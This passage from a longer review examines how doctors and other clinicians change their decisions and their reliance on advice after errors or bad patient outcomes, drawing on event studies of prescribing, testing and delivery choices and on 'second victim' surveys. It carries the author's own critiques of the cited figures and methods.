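Other organisations keep records of people accepting and overriding algorithms, but researchers have mostly used them to study different questions. Gill and colleagues mention field studies of product planning, pricing and the positioning of taxis, and say that few give direct evidence of how people react to algorithmic recommendations. In one that does, by Liu and colleagues, store managers kept their original attitude to an algorithm even after it had produced good results. The managers' attitudes seem to have changed less in response to results than the patients' behaviour did, but this finding concerns an algorithm's good results rather than a manager's own failed override.

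Several retail studies have examined whether overriding an algorithm improves results. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override demand forecasts. Their overrides helped in some circumstances and hurt in others. The paper also cites research suggesting that store managers' discretion can raise profits, because managers have information that the system lacks. Records like these could support the same test as the insulin-dose records if they show when a merchant learned that an override had failed and what the merchant did with the next forecast.

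The content of the next piece of advice would also matter. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* combined two experiments, a field study and interviews about AI advice on investments, and found that experts' acceptance depended on what the AI advised. They trusted it more with explicit knowledge than with tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. A researcher who ignored this might attribute a change in reliance to the person when it was due to different advice.

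In public services, people never discover some of their errors. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score may learn that the defendant was arrested again, but a judge who detains a defendant despite a low score cannot find out whether the defendant would have committed a crime. Similarly, child protection workers who remove a child from home cannot find out whether the child would have been safe there. The errors they learn about are therefore mostly errors of leniency, and the natural response is to become stricter. In a study limited to high scores, this strictness would look like greater reliance on the algorithm. The same problem arises with a radiologist who has become afraid of missing tumours.

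Doctors who dismiss a warning about a prescription may not hear of the result either, especially if another hospital treats the patient. To study how the radiologist reacted to her error, a hospital would have to link her decision on the missed cancer, the tool's output for that scan, and her response to the tool's later flags. It would also need the date she learned of the diagnosis, because she could not react to the error before then.

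## What doctors do with the next patient

Few hospitals keep the records needed to link a doctor's error to her later use of machine advice. Researchers have instead used ordinary medical records to find a case that went badly, or was memorable for another reason, and check how the same doctor treated her next patients. These studies include no data on machine advice and rarely show whether the doctor made a mistake, but they complement the laboratory experiments because the patients and the harm were real.

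### How an event study works

A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can kill. Its main symptom, shortness of breath, usually has another cause, so emergency doctors must decide which breathless patients to test. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined whether doctors test more people just after diagnosing a clot. The data covered 7,370 doctors and 416,720 visits to 104 hospitals for US military veterans. On average, doctors tested 9.0% of breathless patients.

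Ly used an event study, which lines doctors up by the date of an event instead of by the calendar. Day 0 is the day a doctor diagnosed a clot. Ly divided the 60 days on either side of it into ten-day blocks and estimated how much testing in each block differed from testing in the ten days just before the diagnosis. The method compares each doctor only with himself or herself, so doctors who always test a lot do not distort the result. Ly also adjusted for the patients' age, pulse, history of cancer and other risk factors.

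A doctor who tests more people will find more clots, so a spell of heavy testing could lead to the diagnosis instead of following from it. If so, testing should already be high in the blocks before day 0, but Ly found no significant sign of this.

The method also assumes that nothing else changed on day 0. Ly found that patients seen afterwards were much like those seen before. Doctors did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays, as they might have if they had become more thorough in general. They also did not test more for clots after diagnosing a collapsed lung, an equally dramatic but unrelated condition.

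In the first ten days after a clot diagnosis, testing rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), or about one extra test for every 72 breathless patients. Ly found no significant change in the following 50 days and concluded that the increase does not persist.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. As Ly acknowledges, the uncertainty in every later block was wide enough to include a rise as large as the first one. Over the whole 60 days after the diagnosis, testing was also 0.87 points higher than over the 60 days before. If the rise had lasted only ten days, the average would have been about

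1.4 / 6 ≈ 0.23

The two comparisons have different starting points, so they need not agree exactly, but they fit a smaller rise that lasted for weeks better than one that stopped on the eleventh day.

The doctors in this study had found the clot, so they had not made an error. Fear of a lawsuit is also an unlikely explanation, because doctors at these hospitals cannot be sued in civil court for malpractice. Ly favors an explanation based on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

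A radiologist who correctly spots an unusual cancer may call more women back for further tests the following week, just because cancer is on her mind. If she also calls more women back after missing a cancer, researchers studying errors should compare the two increases before attributing the second to guilt or lost confidence.

It is harder to say whether the extra tests were an overreaction. One patient's clot is almost no evidence about the next patient's, since clots are not contagious. But the doctors may have been testing too few people before, and the diagnosis may have reminded them of a real danger. Ly could not check whether the share of tests that found a clot changed after day 0, because the study's design guarantees that no clots were diagnosed in the period before it.

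### After a complicated birth

A birth is either vaginal or by caesarean section, so an obstetrician who has had a bad result with one can easily switch to the other. In *Heuristics in the delivery room* (2021), the health economist Manasvini Singh looked for this switching in 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two academic hospitals over 21 years. The bad results were complications such as distress in the baby, heavy bleeding and tearing.

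The changes were small. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, after a complicated caesarean the doctor's next patient was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver vaginally, depending on the statistical model. After a complicated vaginal delivery, the next patient was 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to have a caesarean. An increase of 0.1 points is one extra caesarean per thousand such patients.

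Li and Colby (2021) describe Singh's method and checks in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary published with the study. Singh compared births that followed a complicated vaginal delivery with births that followed an uncomplicated one, and did the same for caesareans. This comparison avoids the false effect that regression to the mean could create in the insulin records. The switching remained after Singh adjusted for the doctor's fatigue, the number of patients on the ward and scheduled caesareans, and it appeared across 2,560 versions of the statistical model.

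Doctors switched after complications in their last delivery, but complications two, three or four patients earlier had no effect. The switching also disappeared when more than 72 hours separated the two births. Unlike Forder and Dyson's rock, paper, scissors players, doctors switched more after worse results, with more numerous or more severe complications.

Li and Colby regard the switching as a mistake. Two women who give birth one after the other with the same doctor usually have too little in common to justify it. Switching was also associated with slightly worse results, including a higher chance that the mother or baby died.

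The short duration also suggests that doctors are not simply learning from the result, because a doctor who had learned something useful about caesareans would still know it four days later. In *What Passed Is Past?*, a conference abstract based on an earlier version of the work, Singh (2019) simulated a rational obstetrician who learns from each result and concluded that purely rational learning could not explain real doctors' switching.

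The same abstract has one result in favour of learning, which is that the worst-performing doctors who frequently switched improved significantly over time. However, the abstract covers one hospital and about four years, and the later study found that doctors who relied more on switching had worse results over time.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021) repeats an estimate by Singh that the habit leads to about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries per hospital each year. These figures look too high. The two hospitals averaged about 2,056 deliveries a year each, and applying the largest estimated increases to all of them gives

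2,056 × 1.1% ≈ 23 and 2,056 × 2.4% ≈ 49

But only deliveries that follow a complication can be affected, and each of those follows either a complicated caesarean or a complicated vaginal delivery, not both. If Singh calculated the figures this way, the true numbers must be much lower.

It is also hard to tell from the records whether a doctor made an error. Singh's list of complications includes obstructed labour and distress in the baby, which are often the reason for a caesarean rather than its result. A doctor who performed one promptly may have made an excellent decision, yet the case would be recorded as a complicated caesarean. Most of these events are probably bad luck, or at least not clear mistakes, so the study shows how doctors react to bad results in general.

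Doctors may react much more strongly to rare disasters. Patient Safety Solutions describes its own experience with women who attempt a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean, which carries a small risk that the uterus will tear. Hospitals had encouraged such births, but after an obstetrician encountered a tear, or even heard of one, the rate of such births would fall sharply. This is an anecdote without figures, but it is a reason not to assume that Singh's average applies after a catastrophe.

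### Harm from acting and harm from holding back

Warfarin prevents blood clots. It lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, but can also cause dangerous bleeding. A doctor can therefore harm a patient by prescribing it or by failing to. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used Ontario health records to compare how doctors reacted to the two kinds of harm.

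The researchers identified 530 doctors who had a patient with a major bleed while taking warfarin, and who treated other patients with the same heart condition both in the 90 days before the bleed and in the 90 days after it. For each doctor, they compared the last of these other patients before the bleed with the first one after it. They did the same for 704 doctors whose patient had a stroke while not taking warfarin. They then repeated the comparisons using later patients from each of three further periods, up to about a year after the event.

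The table shows the later patient's odds of receiving warfarin relative to the earlier patient's. A figure of 1 means no change, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 90 | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.00) | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.19) |
| 91 to 180 | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.79) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34) |
| 181 to 270 | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.81) | 1.22 (0.96 to 1.55) |
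| 271 to 360 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.97) | 1.23 (0.96 to 1.58) |

In the second period, the drop after a bleed was equivalent to a fall from 48% of patients to about 36%. This was far larger than the changes Ly and Singh found and lasted for most of a year. The same doctors did not change how often they prescribed ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug, so they had not become reluctant to prescribe in general. The drop may have been smaller in the first 90 days because some doctors had not yet heard about the bleed. Choudhry and colleagues could not tell when, or whether, each doctor found out.

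The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference between bleeds and strokes. A bleed caused by a drug is dramatic and easy to remember. Doctors may also feel more regret about harm they caused by acting than about harm they allowed by doing nothing, which the physician Alvan Feinstein called the "chagrin factor".

It is fairly safe to conclude that bleeds affected prescribing more than strokes did. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the two groups of doctors as separate, gives a p-value of about 0.28 for the difference in the first 90 days, so chance could easily explain it in that period. The p-value is below 0.01 in each of the three later periods.

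The conclusion that strokes had no effect is less safe. The study could reliably detect only a rise of about 30% or more in the odds of prescribing, and the last two figures in the stroke column are above 1. Doctors may have learned a little from the strokes, or warfarin may have become more popular in general.

Regression to the mean could also explain part of the pattern. A doctor's willingness to prescribe warfarin probably varies over time. Bleeds on the drug are more likely after a spell of heavy prescribing, and strokes without it are more likely after a spell of light prescribing. If doctors then drifted back to their usual habits, prescribing would fall after bleeds and rise after strokes, even if the doctors didn't react to either event. To rule this out, researchers could compare doctors whose patients bled on warfarin with similar doctors who prescribed it at the same time to a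 patient who did not bleed.

Doctors in the study seem to have changed their prescribing most after a patient bled on the drug, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they learned mainly from their mistakes. Bleeding on a drug that was right for the patient is bad luck, whereas a stroke in a patient not taking the drug may follow from a doctor's error, although some of those patients probably had good reasons not to take it. Doctors' wariness after a bleed probably harmed their other patients, since guidelines put more than 90% of those in the study at high risk of stroke.

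### When someone else did the procedure

A colonoscopy, in which a specialist examines the bowel with a camera, can detect cancer early but occasionally causes bleeding or a tear. Family doctors usually recommend the test rather than perform it. *Assessing the impact of colonoscopy complications on use of colonoscopy* (Keating, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) covered 30,704 US doctors with 5.4 million patients aged 65 or over. About 16% of the doctors had at least one patient who went into hospital or died because of such a complication.

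In the second quarter after the complication, the doctor's other patients had 2.1% fewer colonoscopies than expected. The researchers found no significant change in the first, third or fourth quarter. They attribute the delay to the time between recommending a colonoscopy and carrying it out. An average doctor in the study had only 2.5 patients a quarter who underwent the test, so the drop amounts to

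2.5 × 0.021 ≈ 0.05

or one fewer colonoscopy for every 19 doctors or so. The number of mammograms did not change, and neither did the number of colonoscopies among patients of other doctors in the same practice.

The exact size of the drop is also uncertain. When Keating and colleagues analysed younger and older patients separately, the drop in the second quarter was 4.3% in one group and 2.7% in the other. The drop for all patients together would normally lie between these two figures, but it was smaller than both.

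Doctors under about 50 accounted for nearly all of the effect. Their patients had 5.1% fewer colonoscopies in the second quarter, compared with 0.1% fewer for older doctors' patients. Rational updating predicts a larger effect for doctors with shorter records. But Singh found the opposite in obstetrics, where more experienced doctors switched more. The reason is unclear, but it may be that experienced obstetricians have more freedom to act on a hunch, while family doctors of any age have little besides experience to guide them.

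This event is the least like a person's own error of any in these studies, because the family doctor made a standard recommendation and a specialist performed the procedure. That may partly explain the small effect. A doctor who had torn the bowel herself might react much more strongly.

### Operating after a death

These studies measure what doctors chose, and only Singh's also measures how well their patients did. Goldstone, Callaghan and colleagues (2004) studied patient outcomes directly in *Should surgeons take a break after an intraoperative death?* At Papworth Hospital in England, seven surgeons had 81 patients die on the operating table over five years. The researchers identified 233 operations that these surgeons performed in the 48 hours after a death, and matched each with four other operations of the same type and urgency by the same surgeon in the same year.

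The death rate after these operations was 7.7%, compared with 7.9% after the matched operations. But the study was too small to rule out an important effect, since the odds of death could have been anywhere from 40% lower to 90% higher.

Survivors' odds of spending more than a day in intensive care were about 1.6 times as high, and their hospital stays were about 15% longer. Goldstone and colleagues interpret the longer stays as a sign of more complications and therefore worse surgery.

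The longer stays at Papworth may instead show that the surgeons became more cautious, with no loss of skill, which is at least as plausible. A surgeon who has just lost a patient may keep the next one in intensive care for an extra night to be safe. In the abstract of *What Passed is Past?*, Singh (2019) reports that after a patient died, doctors were more likely to send their next patient to intensive care, regardless of either patient's condition. Patients treated after a bad outcome also stayed longer and had more tests.

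The type of death might help distinguish between these explanations. An unexpected death in a routine operation should be more upsetting than a death in an emergency, and is more likely to involve an error. Yet at Papworth the next patients did somewhat better after deaths in routine surgery and somewhat worse after deaths in emergencies. Goldstone and colleagues suggest that emergencies leave surgeons tired, while unexpected deaths make them more careful. The difference had a p-value of 0.29, so it may be due to chance.

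Singh's intensive care data allow a more direct test of learning. Doctors may learn a lot from an unexpected death but little from an expected one, so if they were learning, they should react more to the unexpected death. According to the abstract, they increased treatment by the same amount after both. This is the best evidence in these studies that doctors react to the bad outcome itself, whether or not they can learn from it, though the abstract does not give the size of the effects.

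The Papworth results also leave out surgeons who were too shaken to continue, because they would have no next operation to measure. In a survey that accompanied the study, about half of UK heart surgeons said they had at some time stopped work for the rest of the day after such a death. A study of radiologists could have the same problem if those most upset by a missed cancer took time off or moved to other work.

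### From treatment choices to machine advice

The table puts the changes in doctors' choices side by side.

| What happened | What changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor correctly diagnosed a lung clot | Testing rose 1.4 points from 9% | Clearly for ten days, perhaps for weeks |
| Complicated birth | Use of the other delivery method rose 0.1 to 2.4 points | Less than 72 hours |
| Bleed on warfarin | Warfarin use fell by up to 12 points from 48% | Most of a year |
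| Stroke without warfarin | No clear change | None detected |
| Complication after a colonoscopy | Colonoscopies fell 2.1% | One quarter |

Most of the changes are small and brief on average. A rise of 1.4 points could mean that every doctor became slightly more cautious, or that one in ten became 14 points more likely to test while the rest did not change. Averages over many ordinary complications are also a poor guide to the worst cases. A small change would be invisible in any one doctor. A hospital would need about 7,000 of that doctor's cases before the event and 7,000 after it to detect a rise from 9% to 10.4% by the usual statistical standards.

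The warfarin effect was larger and lasted longer than the others. Slow feedback may be one reason. An obstetrician soon delivers another baby, and it usually goes well. A doctor who stops prescribing warfarin gets no such reassurance, because they no longer see their patients take it without bleeding.

None of these changes directly shows a change in reliance, and a radiologist's new fear of missing tumours does not either, for the same reason. A doctor who has become wary of warfarin will more often reject a machine's advice to prescribe it and more often accept its advice to withhold it, even if her opinion of the machine has not changed.

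Published guidelines and risk scores are the closest thing to machine advice in these records. Doctors who gave less warfarin to patients at high risk of stroke were probably moving further from the guidelines. Ly adjusted for several parts of the Wells score, a formula for estimating the risk of a lung clot, and still found that doctors tested more after a recent diagnosis. The records do not show whether doctors used the formula, but if they did, it did not keep their decisions consistent. A formula remembered from training is also easier to ignore than a flag on a screen.

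A better study for the radiologist's case would start with clots that doctors missed. Emergency departments could identify breathless patients who were sent home without a test and came back within days with a clot. To separate the effect of the error from the effect of a vivid case, they could compare the later decisions of doctors who missed a clot with those of doctors who found one. In a department that uses software to estimate the risk of a clot, the same records could show whether doctors followed its estimates more often after the miss.

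That question matters because researchers often propose decision tools to reduce these reactions. Ly recommends software that supports doctors' decisions, Singh suggests algorithms that propose the best treatment for each patient, and Li and Colby prefer simple decision trees, partly because doctors may not trust complicated algorithms. These remedies depend on doctors following the tool just after a bad case, and none of these studies tested whether doctors do this.

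## What clinicians report after harming a patient

Medical records can show that doctors prescribed less warfarin after a patient bled, but not whether those doctors had lost confidence, felt guilty or feared criticism. Researchers can ask clinicians about these reactions in surveys and interviews. The answers also provide evidence on whether a serious error lowers people's general confidence in themselves, which small errors did not reliably do in the laboratory studies. However, clinicians have to describe their own feelings and behaviour, often years later, and researchers usually have nothing to check the answers against.

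### How "second victim" became a research term

In *Medical error*, Wu (2000) writes that medical errors wound doctors as well as patients. He calls patients the "first and obvious victims" and doctors the second victims. He describes doctors who replay the event and question their competence. Some blame the patient or their colleagues, and some eventually lose their nerve. Wu recalls that when he was a trainee doctor, another trainee overlooked signs on a heart tracing that fluid was pressing on a patient's heart. The patient was in the operating room late that night, and colleagues soon decided that the trainee was incompetent. Wu secretly wondered whether he could have made the same mistake.

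Wu's article was a short editorial, not a study. In an interview with PSNet, a patient-safety website funded by the US government, he said he had been thinking about the subject since he asked trainees to describe their worst mistakes. The answers were supposed to be anonymous, but one trainee came up to him and apologised.

Scott, Hirschinger and colleagues (2009), in *The natural history of recovery for the healthcare provider "second victim"*, turned the idea into a definition. A second victim is a health worker who is involved in an unexpected adverse event, an error or an injury to a patient, and whom the event traumatises. The definition therefore includes people who did nothing wrong. The researchers interviewed 31 staff of the University of Missouri's health system, about a third of them doctors, and described six stages of recovery:

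1. **Chaos and accident response.** The clinician tries to work out what happened, often while still treating the patient.
2. **Intrusive reflections.** The clinician replays the event and feels inadequate.
3. **Restoring personal integrity.** The clinician looks for support and wonders whether colleagues will ever trust them again.
4. **Enduring the inquisition.** The institution investigates, and the clinician worries about losing a job or licence.
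5. **Obtaining emotional first aid.** The clinician seeks help but may not know whom it is safe to talk to.
6. **Moving on.** The clinician drops out, survives or thrives.

Some clinicians drop out, which can mean changing roles or workplaces as well as leaving the profession. Others survive, performing as expected but remaining troubled, or thrive, making something good of the experience. Scott and colleagues' description of thriving includes not basing one's practice on a single event, which is close to what a person updating rationally would do.

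Of the 31 people, 20 said they had lost confidence, 20 said they had found it hard to concentrate, and 10 said they had avoided the area where they cared for patients. Many relived the event when they met a patient with a similar name or diagnosis. If the radiologist reacts this way, she may be most distracted when she sees a shadow like the one she missed, which is also when she most needs to judge the tool's advice well.

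Scott and colleagues call the course of recovery largely predictable, but they studied people from one health system and interviewed each person only once, an average of 14 months after the event. The stages are a useful summary of what people remember, but they can't be used to predict when the radiologist will reach each one.

### How often clinicians lose confidence

For *The emotional impact of medical errors on practicing physicians* (2007), Amy Waterman and colleagues surveyed 3,171 doctors in the US and Canada, 64% of those eligible. According to PSNet's *Second Victims* (2019), 92% had been involved in events ranging from near misses to serious errors, and 81% reported some related job stress. A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but did not. *Medical errors significant source of stress for doctors* (2007), a news report on the survey, gives the answers by severity:

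| Reported effect | Serious error | Minor error | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More anxiety about future errors | 66% | 56% | 51% |
| Less confidence at work | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| Less job satisfaction | 48% | 34% | 32% |
| More sleeplessness | 48% | 33% | 34% |
| Damage to reputation | 15% | 9% | 10% |

About half of the doctors who had made a serious error said it had reduced their confidence. The confidence account depends on the claim that errors can cause self-doubt, and these reports are better evidence for it than the laboratory studies. But the other half did not report this effect, so under that account we should not expect every doctor to rely more on a machine after a serious error.

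The gap between serious errors and near misses is harder to explain as clinicians rationally updating their view of their own skill, because harm alone is not evidence of how skilled they are. But some of the gap may be reasonable, since the serious errors may also have involved worse mistakes.

A newer review, *Second victim syndrome in surgeons* (Bryan, Ketley and colleagues, 2026), produced a lower figure. It combined 36 studies of surgeons after adverse events, not all of which were errors. An estimated 56% of the surgeons felt anxious, 54% felt guilty and 36% lost self-esteem or confidence in their ability. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is wide (21% to 54%) because results varied so much between studies.

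Most clinicians seem to recover, though not always quickly. In one study in the review, the emotional effects lasted less than six months for 74% of 467 surgeons, but 13% still had symptoms after a year. *The second victim phenomenon in Japan* (Aikawa, Tomooka and colleagues, 2026) found slower recovery in a survey of 884 health workers, of whom 690 reported some effect. The published counts show that 306 of the 690 (44%) had recovered within a month, while 209 (30%) took more than a year or still had symptoms. Aikawa and colleagues say their results fit earlier findings that most people recover within a month, but fewer than half of the affected workers in their survey did.

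The Japanese survey asked each person about their most memorable incident, and the patient died in about a third of these, so respondents were describing unusually bad cases. The radiologist's missed cancer could easily be such a case.

These periods are much longer than the three days or less for which obstetricians changed their choices after a complicated birth. Clinicians can evidently feel bad for months without making measurably different decisions, at least on average. So the length of the radiologist's distress is a poor guide to how long her use of the tool will change.

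### Why the figures vary so much

Some of the variation comes from how researchers ask. In the studies that Bryan and colleagues reviewed, the share of surgeons with signs of post-traumatic stress disorder ranged from 0.3% to 36.2%. The highest figure came from a study of 47 surgeons that used a questionnaire with a low threshold for concern. The lowest came from a study of 292 surgeons that used a screening test requiring at least six of ten symptoms. That study also measured anxiety on a standard scale and found it in 8.3% of surgeons, compared with about 6% of the general population. Far more surgeons say they felt anxious than score highly on such a scale.

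In Aikawa and colleagues' Japanese survey, 41% of respondents chose loss of self-confidence from a list of possible reactions, but only 16% met the threshold for reduced professional self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to do the job) on a scored questionnaire. A radiologist could report losing self-confidence after an error without losing enough to change how she responds when software flags a scan.

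Reported rates also depend on how studies define the experience. In *Second Victims Among Austrian Nurses (SeViD-A2 Study)*, 82% of nurses recognised themselves as second victims after reading a short explanation, but the cause they named most often was aggression by patients or relatives, not an error or an injury to a patient. *Understanding the Second Victim Phenomenon Among Healthcare Workers* used a scored questionnaire about adverse events in an Italian hospital and reported psychological distress at 23.5%. The two figures measure different experiences, so the gap doesn't show that Austrian nurses suffer more.

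The reported rates may depend most on who answers the survey. Aikawa and colleagues sent theirs to mailing lists with 18,266 members and could use 4.8% of the possible responses. People who had a painful experience to report were probably more likely to reply. In the extreme case, if nobody else on the lists had been affected, the true rate would be about 4% instead of 78%. The North American survey is more trustworthy in this respect, although its data are from 2003 and 2004.

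It is also hard to tell what caused what. PSNet describes a study of trainee doctors in which depression became three times as common after an error, but depressed or exhausted doctors may also make more errors. *Self-Reported Medical Errors and Primary Care Physicians' Performance and Confidence*, a study in China, linked errors that harmed or could have harmed patients with poorer performance and lower confidence. The errors may have reduced the doctors' confidence and performance, or less capable doctors may have made more errors. To find out, researchers would need to measure confidence both before and after an error.

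### What clinicians say they changed

Two surveys of doctors used similar lists of changes in practice after an error, divided into constructive changes, such as seeking information, and defensive ones. Ben Saida, Grira and colleagues (*North-African doctors as second victims of medical errors*, 2022) surveyed doctors at two Tunisian hospitals, 268 of whom reported an error. Bari, Khan and Rathore (*Medical errors; causes, consequences, emotional response and resulting behavioral change*, 2016) surveyed trainees at a children's hospital in Pakistan, 128 of whom had encountered an error.

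| Reported change | Classed as | Tunisia | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask seniors for advice | Constructive | 72% | 85% |
| Ask peers for advice | Constructive | 65% | 68% |
| Read more | Constructive | 79% | 50% |
| Personally confirm data | Constructive | 53% | 69% |
| Trust others' judgment less | Constructive | 16% | 53% |
| Order more tests | Defensive | Not listed | 31% |
| Keep errors to oneself | Defensive | 12% | 23% |
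| See fewer patients | Defensive | Not listed | 16% |
| Avoid similar patients | Defensive | 7% | 11% |

In Pakistan, 93% also said they had become more careful. Constructive changes were clearly more common than defensive ones in both surveys, but the size of the difference is uncertain because doctors are more willing to say they have become more careful than to admit that they hide mistakes or avoid patients.

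Ben Saida and colleagues also understate the defensive changes. They say only 5% of doctors reported any, but 32 of the 268 said they kept mistakes to themselves and 18 said they avoided similar patients. The true share must be between 12% and 19%, depending on how many doctors gave both answers.

For the radiologist, the most interesting answers are about advice. At least 50 of the trainees in Pakistan must have given two answers that seem to conflict, because 109 of the 128 sought more advice from seniors and 69 trusted others' judgment less:

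109 + 69 − 128 = 50

These answers are compatible because asking for advice is different from following it. A trainee who consults a senior more often but checks the answer before acting may have become better at telling good advice from bad, while one who asks many people and believes none of them has not. The survey can't distinguish between the two.

The labels also do not show whether the changes improved care. Ordering more tests counts as defensive even when a doctor has been testing too little and is right to order more. Becoming more careful counts as constructive, although it might lead the radiologist to recall more healthy women.

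Bryan and colleagues estimate that 21.5% of surgeons coped by avoiding certain procedures, situations or patients (confidence interval 8% to 47%). The raw total across the five studies is lower, at 167 of 1,288 surgeons, or 13%. Surgeons also reported ordering more tests and calling a colleague sooner. In two small studies, 25 of 197 said their performance or decisions had suffered. One surgeon was too upset after a complication to finish an operation that they felt capable of finishing.

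Respondents to the Japanese survey also reported mixed effects. Most (57%) said they had overcome the incident and used it to improve, but 26% reported defensive or overprotective behaviour and 39% reported poor concentration. The concentration figure offers some support for the distress account, but nobody tested whether those respondents' decisions had become worse.

Some of what people mean by greater care is clearer from interviews. Balogun, Adekanmbi and Balogun interviewed 31 trainee surgeons in Nigeria for *Surgical residents as "second victims" following exposure to medical errors* (2023). Of these, 28 had been directly involved in an error. Most commonly, trainees resolved to examine patients and operate more carefully. One had learned when to call a superior, one planned to write a protocol for each type of case, and another now listened to even the most junior member of the team.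 One described losing confidence and gradually regaining it.

Yet few of these trainees considered turning to senior consultants for support, mainly because they did not want to seem incompetent. Software could have an advantage here, because the radiologist can ask it for a second opinion without revealing her doubts to a colleague. If fear of looking incompetent keeps her from asking people, she could use the tool more even though she trusts it no more than before.

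### Regret without an avoidable error

Clinicians may change their practice for the wrong reason if they regret decisions that were sound. *Regret among primary care physicians* (Müller, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 29 cases reported by German doctors, mostly general practitioners, whose diagnoses later proved wrong. In 26 of them, the illness was more serious than the doctor had first thought. For example, one patient's apparent muscle strain was a clot that had spread to the lungs.

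The researchers judged that an earlier diagnosis was realistic in only 10 of the 29 cases, but 27 of the doctors expressed regret, often in strong words such as shock and shame. These 27 must include at least 17 of the 19 doctors for whom an earlier diagnosis was not realistic. Regret was stronger when the patient suffered serious harm, but did not seem to depend on whether anyone could have prevented it.

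The survey shows that doctors can feel responsible when the evidence against their judgment is weak. It can't establish how common regret is, because the respondents were a small and unusual group, fewer than 1% of the doctors who received the invitation, and the researchers had to judge each case from a short description.

The doctors' regret seemed milder when others had made the same mistake. One doctor, an ear, nose and throat specialist and a neurologist had all treated a woman's dizziness as harmless before a scan showed a brain tumour. The first doctor was shocked, but relieved not to be the only one who had missed it. This relief makes sense, because a mistake that three doctors make is weaker evidence against any one of them. A radiologist who wrongly passed a scan as clear might feel similar relief if an AI tool had done the same, but she might just as easily come to doubt the tool.

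In a British study, *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons*, Laverty, Stevenson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 consultant surgeons who had each had a patient come to harm during or after a transplant. The surgeons felt a duty to learn from these events. One concluded that their own technique for joining blood vessels was not as good as they had believed, and went to watch how colleagues did it. But surgeons also warned against overcorrecting after an isolated case, and one argued that a bad result is no reason to change a decision that was right.

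Caution can also harm patients, because a patient who does not receive a kidney stays on dialysis, which is dangerous too. Many of the surgeons said they took fewer risks just after an adverse event and later returned to their usual level. One thought a surgeon whose first case was a disaster might remain cautious for an entire career. This fits the idea that an error affects a person more when they have a short track record.

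Some surgeons also described pressure from colleagues. One had sometimes considered changing a decision because of how peers might see it, rather than because it was wrong. This supports the blame account and suggests that colleagues' opinions can influence a clinician who does not expect a lawsuit.

Laverty and colleagues conclude that surgeons changed their practice mainly when they believed that a poor decision had led to the harm. I would treat this as describing what the surgeons intended, because the obstetricians who switched methods after complications might well have said the same. One transplant surgeon noticed that joining the blood vessels now took slightly longer, and suspected that this came from checking more without realising it. If surgeons can miss changes in how they operate, the radiologist may not notice that she now accepts a few more flags in every hundred.

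### Whether peer support helps

Most distressed clinicians turn to their colleagues. Bryan and colleagues estimate that 72.5% of surgeons talked to colleagues after an adverse event, while 11% used counselling or other professional help and 2% contacted a regional or national support service. The transplant surgeons also preferred informal conversations to formal services.

The University of Missouri built a programme around this preference. Colleagues and managers with basic training offer the first support, trained peers in high-risk units help those who need more, and a small group receives professional counselling. According to PSNet, these levels should meet the needs of about 60%, 30% and 10% of affected staff, respectively. These figures are estimates of need and don't measure how much the support helps.

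In the Japanese survey, support from colleagues was strongly related to lower distress. On scales from 1 to 5, each extra point of support went with 0.58 points less distress, after Aikawa and colleagues adjusted for other factors. A less punitive response to errors also went with less distress, but support from supervisors and institutions was not significantly related to it. These results may not simply show that good colleagues reduce distress. Distressed people may find their colleagues less supportive, or may receive less support because they withdraw, and respondents who rated their unit's teamwork more highly were slightly more distressed.

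Talking may also affect which changes clinicians make. *Toward Constructive Change After Making a Medical Error* (Harrison, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 studies and concluded that helpful conversations, coping methods and opportunities to learn may influence distress and later practice. One of the studies, of 272 operating-room nurses, found more constructive changes among those who sought support and tried to solve the problem. In Pakistan, trainees who told nobody about their error reported more defensive changes. But people who already intend to improve may find it easier to talk, and few of the reviewed studies followed anyone over time.

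There is much less evidence from trials. Harrison and colleagues say that researchers have evaluated some support programmes for cost and perceived usefulness, but that there is no evidence-based psychological treatment for the distress of making a medical error. Laverty and colleagues cite research that found limited benefit from single debriefing sessions after traumatic events in general. No trial appears to have tested whether peer support makes clinicians' later decisions more accurate.

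Reassurance after an error could restore a clinician's confidence without improving her decisions. If a colleague tells the radiologist that anyone would have missed the cancer, she may regain her confidence and overrule the tool more often. That would help if the miss was bad luck and she reads such scans better than the tool does, but it would hurt if the miss had exposed a weakness. Reviewing her full record would be useful alongside sympathy. One study that Bryan and colleagues describe found that surgeons benefited from comparing their complication rates with those of their peers. Surgeons could learn from such a comparison whether they are performing well or need to improve.

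### A disputed name

Many patients' advocates and some doctors object to calling clinicians victims. In a 2019 *BMJ* editorial, Melissa Clarkson of the University of Kentucky called for medicine to abandon the term (reported in Fleiss, 2019, *Healthcare Providers Second Victims of Medical Errors*). Lesaca (2026), in *The second victim label ignores patient safety reality*, argues that the word can offend a family that has just lost someone, and that it draws attention away from accountability. Some doctors dislike it because it makes them sound passive and helpless.

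Lesaca, a psychiatrist, also thinks the label helps institutions avoid responsibility. If a nurse with twice the safe number of patients gives the wrong drug, a hospital can offer counselling and leave the staffing unchanged. On this view, the term does less harm by excusing the nurse than by directing attention to her feelings when the hospital should be fixing the conditions that led to the error.

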